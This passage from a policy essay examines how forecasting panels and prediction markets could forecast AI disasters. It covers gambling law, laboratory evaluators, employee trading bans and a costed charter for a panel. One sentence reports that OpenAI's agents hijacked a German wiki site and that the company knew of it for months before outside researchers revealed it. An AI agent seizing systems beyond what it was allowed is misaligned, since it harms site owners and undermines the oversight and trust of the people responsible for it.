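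These rules don't cover play money or scored forecasts, because Manifold traders receive nothing they can spend and Metaculus forecasters don't buy anything. An organiser can therefore ask either group about an AI-enabled terrorist attack without the CFTC's approval. Cash prizes do not necessarily change this if entry is free. An entry fee would make the contest look more like gambling, and state laws differ on how much skill a contest must involve to avoid being treated as gambling.

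Insurance also falls outside the Special Rule. An insurer can sell a company cover against terrorism and keep the premium if no attack comes. In economic terms the insurer is betting against an attack, but insurance law applies, and it requires the customer to have something to lose.

### Britain and the European Union

British law regulates who offers a bet more than what the bet is about. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include a bet on "the likelihood of anything occurring or not occurring", which would cover a bet on an AI disaster. A company would need a licence from the Gambling Commission to offer one. Unlike the Special Rule, the Act has no list of suspect subjects, but the Commission can set conditions on a licence. Insurance on a particular person's life remains subject to the Act of 1774.

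Betting with inside knowledge may also be a crime in Britain, where the Gambling Act makes cheating an offence. In 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people, some of them Conservative Party officials, over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. The same offence could apply to an AI laboratory employee who bet on an undisclosed theft of model weights.

The rules are tighter if a contract counts as a financial product instead of a bet. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority banned firms from selling binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, to ordinary consumers. EU regulators had introduced a similar temporary ban across the Union in 2018, and national rules later replaced it.

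Those bans would probably not cover most AI contracts in the EU. The EU's list of financial derivatives includes contracts on the weather, freight rates and official economic statistics, but it doesn't clearly include contracts on the number of deaths caused by AI systems. A contract outside the list would fall under gambling law, which each of the 27 member states sets for itself. Polymarket blocked traders in France in November 2024 after the French gambling regulator began looking into it, and German law allows licensed bookmakers to take bets on sport but not on political or social events. An exchange that wanted a single European price for the risk of an AI disaster would have to satisfy the regulators in every member state, or exclude customers in the countries that refused.

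## Designing an institution to forecast AI disasters

A government that wants forecasts of AI disasters could set up a panel, a market or a mixture of the two. It can learn something from four earlier institutions.

| Institution | Money at stake | Sponsor | Wording | Openness | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | At most $100 a bet | The Pentagon | Broad indicators for eight countries, plus total deaths from terrorism | 100 testers first, then the public | Cancelled in 2003, a day after senators attacked it |
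| Intelligence tournaments | None at first, later prizes | US intelligence agencies | Wars, attacks and changes of leader by a set date | Volunteers | No outcry, but hardly any official use |
| Life insurance | Often enough to replace a breadwinner's income | Private insurers | The death of one named person | Buyers who would suffer a loss | Respectable after about a century |
| Exchanges in 2026 | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars on one subject | Private companies | Often a named person or a single day | Almost any adult | Fast growth, some withdrawn contracts, a new federal rule |

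These institutions differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. Five yes-or-no features have 32 possible combinations, and the table covers only four cases. The tournaments therefore don't show that scoring forecasters is enough to keep the public from objecting. People condemned the wildfire site Wyldfyre even though its bets were only simulated.

The cases are better evidence of what is possible. A government can run scored forecasts about wars for years without a public outcry, and its officials can ignore the forecasts throughout that time.

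### Who pays, and who stakes money

If a government sponsored the forecasts, officials would be more likely to read them, but legislators could cancel the programme after one bad headline. AI laboratories have plenty of money and the best information, but they would be paying for forecasts of their own failures. A levy on the laboratories, collected by the government and fixed for five years, would be safer than voluntary gifts. The laboratories should have no say over the questions.

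An exchange can have similar conflicts of interest. In July 2026 ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup football matches, according to Dina's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026). The odds were labelled "Source: Kalshi", with no link and no way to bet through ChatGPT. Football odds create no conflict over AI disasters, but Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* mentions that Kalshi also takes bets on whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, will leave. If Kalshi listed a contract on a failure at OpenAI and ChatGPT displayed the price, OpenAI would be publicising a forecast about itself while knowing more than the traders. Kalshi might also hesitate to list a contract that embarrassed a partner. Nothing suggests that either has happened, so for now this is a reason to require disclosure but not to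 reject Kalshi's prices.

The four views of disaster markets differ most over whether forecasters should stake money. People who think it indecent to profit from death would accept a panel whose forecasts are scored more readily than a market, and might prefer to pay its members a flat fee rather than prizes. Those who worry about sabotage and leaks would mainly want small winnings. Hanson would reply that small winnings attract hobbyists rather than people with something to lose. Supporters of forecasting without open betting can point to the tournaments' accuracy. A sponsor could reasonably begin with a panel that stakes no money and add a small market later if the panel seemed to be missing something.

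### Questions that somebody can settle

Commercial exchanges tend to list questions that people enjoy betting on. Asterisk counts dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million in trading, most of them too low in quality to help anyone make a decision. Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI model, for example, relies on Arena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. A public sponsor can instead ask about losses, thefts and deaths, even if hardly anyone would bet on them for fun.

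Those questions need thresholds, and it can be hard to tell whether a threshold has been met when the estimate is close to it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If people had been betting on whether the speed-up would reach two, the exchange might have paid the No side because of one public sentence that Anthropic itself was unsure about. Asking forecasters to estimate the size of the speed-up would have avoided this problem.

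METR and Anthropic also differed over a warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If two organisations that had both seen the private evidence can't agree on whether a model has crossed such a line, a committee of outsiders should not have to settle bets on it.

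### Evaluators with access inside laboratories

The same evaluators could still help settle narrower questions. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had roughly the same access as Anthropic employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside big banks. It can't veto what they publish, though it can demand redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

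That gap affects settlement because companies can be slow to disclose failures. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site before independent researchers revealed it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026). A question about such incidents that closed during those months would have settled as No, even though an evaluator inside the company might have known the correct answer was Yes.

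When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A settlement committee could use such a conclusion to decide whether anyone had taken a model's weights, but forecasters who lost points would have to take METR's word for it. Redactions may matter less on other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

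SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which is sensible but doesn't deal with friendships.

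The objection about access seems the most serious one for settling questions, because a company would be most tempted to withdraw access when it had something to hide. A charter could require access to continue until every open question is settled, and could name a second evaluator. If a company shut out both evaluators, the committee should publish the reason and record the answer as "unverified", because recording it as No would reward the company for secrecy.

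An exchange would need stricter rules than a panel. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi now uses The Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather contracts, and that the company shows Kalshi's odds in its app. This probably does little harm when the outcome is a thermometer reading. An AI evaluator has to use far more judgement, so it should have no business ties to the exchange. Its staff should also expect traders to pressure them, as bettors pressured Emanuel Fabian over the Iranian missile.

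### What companies' own markets found

Laboratories could also run markets for their own staff. In the 1990s Gerhard Ortner ran one at Siemens in Austria on whether a software project would be finished on time. The traders correctly predicted that it would be late, while the company's planning tools still indicated that it could meet the deadline. Employees may hesitate to give their managers this kind of bad news, and a laboratory's security work could produce a lot of it.

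*Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), by the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, provides broader evidence from markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets forecast better than the companies' experts, reducing mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes) by up to 25%. But Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, and the same bias would be a serious flaw in a market on whether a laboratory will lose control of a model.

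Asterisk notes that Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all tried internal markets, but only on a small scale. Google has used many entertaining questions to attract staff, both in its 2005 market and in its current one, which started in 2020. A laboratory with 2,000 employees may have only a handful who know anything about a security problem and are willing to trade on it. Managers might also dislike a written record that their staff had put the chance of a theft at 30%, since a court could later ask to see it.

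Internal prediction markets could help executives who want to hear bad news, but they would do little for the public, because the company would decide whether anyone outside saw the price.

### Laboratory staff: bans, panels and reports

Employees of AI companies know the most about many of these questions but are the hardest to include. The companies, or the governments regulating them, could stop employees from trading, let them forecast confidentially, or give them a protected way to report what they know.

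More employers are restricting their staff's bets on prediction markets. At least half of the US banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system limit their employees' personal trades on these markets (Haque, 2026, *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*). At one bank, employees may have to give up their gains from prohibited trades and could lose their jobs for repeated violations, though they may still bet on sport and entertainment (The Standard, *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets sources say*). Apple restricted its employees' participation in November 2026 (AppleInsider, 2026, *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets*). But when Semafor approached more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds, few had explicit rules.

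The rules also vary in scope. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, while the gun maker Smith & Wesson bars any position connected to the company. Smith & Wesson's rule is easier to enforce because the company only has to show that an employee took such a position, not what the employee knew. In *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends something close to the broader rule and advises companies to search the exchanges regularly for contracts about themselves.

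The broader rule seems better for laboratories, and it should cover contractors and junior staff. Fortune (2026) reported in May on charges against a Google engineer over bets on Polymarket. Google said he had found the marketing material with a tool that every employee could use.

Enforcement is harder because an employer can't see who owns a pseudonymous account. A ban will therefore mostly deter people who have a good job to lose. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts staked $309,486 on the right outcome within 40 hours, according to figures from the data company Unusual Whales that Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes from Wired.

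A ban also loses whatever information the employees would have revealed. A confidential panel might recover some of it. Staff from several laboratories would give probabilities to an independent organiser, who would publish only a combined forecast. But combining the answers can hide a warning from a few people. Suppose 30 people from five laboratories normally put the chance of a theft of model weights at 5%, and then the six from one laboratory learn of a theft and answer 90%. The median stays at 5%. The mean rises to 22%, but if the organiser published it, journalists and rivals would know that something had happened and would try to work out where.

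The six could also lose their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) links the case to work with an external evaluator. Exactly what they shared isn't public. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, says California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press. A forecast can also disclose confidential information, because an employee who suddenly puts the probability of a theft at 90% reveals much the same thing as a leaked memo. A panel would therefore need each laboratory's written consent, and laboratories might consent only to harmless questions.

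An employee who knows a fact should report it through a protected channel rather than turn it into a probability. Someone who has seen the logs of a theft, for example, should give them to an authority that can warn other companies. One report is enough for a warning, whereas a panel's median forecast may barely reflect what one member knows. Hanson could fairly object that reporting brings an employee trouble and no reward, but a government can pay for information without running a bet. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and an AI regulator could do the same.

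Reports work less well for doubts than for violations. An engineer who thinks a safety test was too easy may have no violation to report, but could express that doubt in a confidential forecast about the whole industry. A laboratory could therefore reasonably ban its staff from trading on AI contracts but let them join a panel on industry-wide questions and report facts about particular failures to a regulator. Staff should not forecast whether their own employer will disclose something, because some of them could influence whether it does.

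### Publishing a forecast and making somebody answer it

Supporters of disaster markets usually want the price to be public at all times, but people may then react to noise. Nechepurenko reports that Polymarket's price for a Trump victory jumped by 11 cents after his debate with President Biden in June 2024, but was only 2 cents above its starting point four hours later. He also cites research finding that the most visible platform in that election was the least accurate. He thinks officials, donors and journalists respond to such prices more than ordinary voters do, and they would be the main readers of a forecast about AI.

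A panel can publish less often and explain more. *SAVE 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system, covering AI among other dangers, that would show competing scenarios instead of reducing every forecast to one number, and would label provisional settlements separately from verified facts. Nobody has built the system, but both rules would suit a small panel and cost almost nothing.

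Publishing forecasts probably won't be enough. Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions, according to Asterisk. Someone must also have a duty to respond. An automatic response, such as halting all new AI releases if the forecast reaches 20%, would be dangerous because it would give the laboratories a strong reason to influence the forecasters and could make the forecast unstable. A duty to reply in public is weaker but easier to defend. Many of the intelligence officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar for their own analysts.

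### A charter for one question

Here is how a public panel might forecast AI-caused losses above $1 billion within a year. The numbers are only a starting point.

**Question.** The text could read:

> Will AI cause a loss of more than $1 billion between 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2028? The loss must come from one event, or from the same fault in several places, and would probably have stayed below $1 billion without the AI system. Misuse counts, as do accidents partly caused by human carelessness. Loss means property damage, interrupted business, stolen money and the cost of repairs. It excludes fines, deaths and falls in share prices.

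A separate question would cover deaths, so nobody has to convert a life into dollars. The reference to one fault in several places accounts for the thousands of businesses that may rely on the same model. Forecasters would also split their answer between accidents and deliberate misuse, which call for different precautions.

**Settlement.** An actuary, an accident investigator and a lawyer, none with financial ties to an AI company, would settle each question. They would rely first on official investigations, then on company accounts and insurers' estimates of total losses, and would ask evaluators such as METR for facts from inside a laboratory. They would give a provisional answer within 90 days of the deadline and a final one within two years. They could revise the provisional answer because no payouts would depend on it.

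**Forecasters.** The panel would have 60 members: 20 specialists in insurance, accidents and computer security, 20 AI researchers who don't work for the leading laboratories, and 20 people with strong forecasting records. Each would receive $2,000 a year.

**Scoring.** Each member would also answer 39 shorter-term questions, on smaller losses and numbers of incidents, and would receive a bonus of

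$1,000 × (1 − average Brier score).

The billion-dollar question can change anyone's bonus by at most $25, which is too little to make even a callous person hope for a disaster, but also too little to make anyone work hard. A member who thinks the chance is 20% but repeats the group's 15% to save effort expects to lose 25 × (0.20 − 0.15)², or about six cents. The panel would depend on its members' interest in the subject and concern for their reputations to motivate careful forecasts. Fees and bonuses would cost at most $180,000 a year.

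The smaller losses would also help check the panel's forecast. Suppose insurers recorded 20 AI-caused losses above $10 million in a year and two above $100 million. If the number kept falling tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, one would expect 0.2 losses a year above $1 billion, which gives about an 18% chance of at least one in a year. A panel that said 2% or 60% would have to explain why it expected the pattern to break. The pattern might break if a fault in a widely used model caused one enormous loss without any smaller ones first.

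**Publication.** Once a month, the organiser would publish each group's median forecast, the range covering the middle half of its forecasts, and the main reasons on each side. It would round forecasts above 10% to the nearest five percentage points. If any group's median rose by ten points or more between reports, the organiser would tell the responsible agency immediately and publish within a week.

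**Trigger.** The panel would forecast the risk if the agency takes no new measures, and again if it adopts a particular one. A measure is worth taking if the first forecast exceeds

*C* ÷ (*f* × *L*),

where *C* is its cost, *f* is the fraction of the risk it removes and *L* is the average loss in such a disaster. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and would remove a quarter of the risk, and the average loss is $2 billion. The threshold is then 20%. If the medians of at least two groups reached it, the agency would have 30 days to say publicly what it would do, or why it would do nothing.

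The agency might have to reply in the first month. Metaculus forecasters gave a similar disaster an 80% chance of happening before 2032, which is about 21% a year if spread evenly over seven years. The panel's forecast could differ because the Metaculus question counts deaths and excludes misuse, but the agency should prepare its reply before the panel begins.

### The same question on an exchange

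A regulated market could replace the panel. Each trader would be limited to 5,000 contracts, and the sponsor would pay for an automated market maker. Several parts of the charter would have to change.

| | Public panel | Capped, regulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Accidents and misuse | Insured losses, without terrorism or war |
| Settlement | A committee, with two years to correct mistakes | One published estimate, final once the exchange pays |
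| Participants | 60 selected people | Anyone whose identity the exchange can verify, except laboratory staff, evaluators and people who produce the estimate |
| Most that one person can gain from a disaster | $25 | Just under $5,000 |
| Publication | Monthly, by group | A live price, with a four-week average for officials |
| Trigger | Two of three medians | The four-week average |

The change in the question is probably the biggest loss. To avoid the risk of breaking the CFTC's rule, the contract would leave out some of the attacks officials worry about most. A market would also make it harder to compare the risk with and without a new safety measure, since that requires extra contracts and more traders.

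In return, traders would have a much stronger reason to correct mistakes. Suppose the market maker uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with *b* set to $20,000, and the price is 15 cents. A trader who buys the full 5,000 Yes contracts pays about $830 and moves the price to 18.5 cents. If the trader is right that the chance is 20%, the expected profit is about $166, compared with six cents on the panel. That might persuade an underwriter to spend an evening on the question. With an opening price of 15 cents, the sponsor would lose at most about $38,000 if the disaster happened and $3,250 if it didn't. Over a single year, the distortion from locked-up money is fairly small.

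Few people would cause a billion-dollar accident to win $4,170. As on the Policy Analysis Market, the cap prevents people from using the market as insurance, so the sponsor could defend it only as a source of forecasts. People who object to profiting from disasters would still object, though perhaps less than to a contract on deaths. They would object more during a disaster, so the exchange should decide beforehand whether to suspend trading when one occurs. If it suspended trading, the panel could keep forecasting, which is a good reason to have a panel even if there is also a market.

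### How these designs could fail

**A hostile headline** could end either the panel or the market. "Government pays experts to guess the next AI disaster" would be unfair to the panel but not quite false. The market would be in more danger because its sponsor would lose the most money when a disaster happened, and a newspaper could report that taxpayers had paid gamblers $38,000 for a blackout. To reduce the risk, the organiser could brief legislators of both parties before launch and publish the exact questions without colourful examples, neither of which DARPA did well.

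**Forecasts that nobody uses** are a more likely problem for the panel. An agency that is required to reply can send the same three paragraphs every time. Journalists already quote market prices, so a market's forecasts might reach officials through the news even if they never asked for them. The panel's charter could end its funding after three years unless the agency can point to a decision that a forecast changed. That test is harsh, since a forecast can be useful by confirming that no change is needed, but without it the panel could continue for years without anyone using its forecasts.

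AI laboratories could capture the institution without bribery by supplying the panel with friendly experts, withholding the facts needed to settle forecasts, or persuading the agency to raise its threshold. Excluding their staff from the main panel helps only a little, because AI researchers often move between laboratories and outside groups. Publishing the three groups' forecasts separately would at least show whether the AI researchers consistently gave lower risk estimates than the insurance specialists.

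The market could be cheaper to influence than it looks. If ten friends of a laboratory each bought 5,000 No contracts, they would push the price from 15 cents to about 1.4 cents. If the true chance were 15%, they would together lose only about $4,500 on average, because they would usually win their bets. Other traders could profit by buying Yes, but the cap limits them too, so it would take about ten of them to restore the price.

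**False precision** affects both designs. The chance of ten years without a billion-dollar loss would be 35% if the yearly risk were 10%, and 11% if it were 20%. A decade of results would therefore not clearly show which forecast had been right, and AI will have changed drastically long before then. The shorter-term questions would show whether the panel can forecast ordinary incidents, but a panel that is good at those could still be wrong about rare disasters. The extra digit in a market price of 14.7 cents would probably mean nothing, though it makes the price look more exact than a panel's "about 15%".
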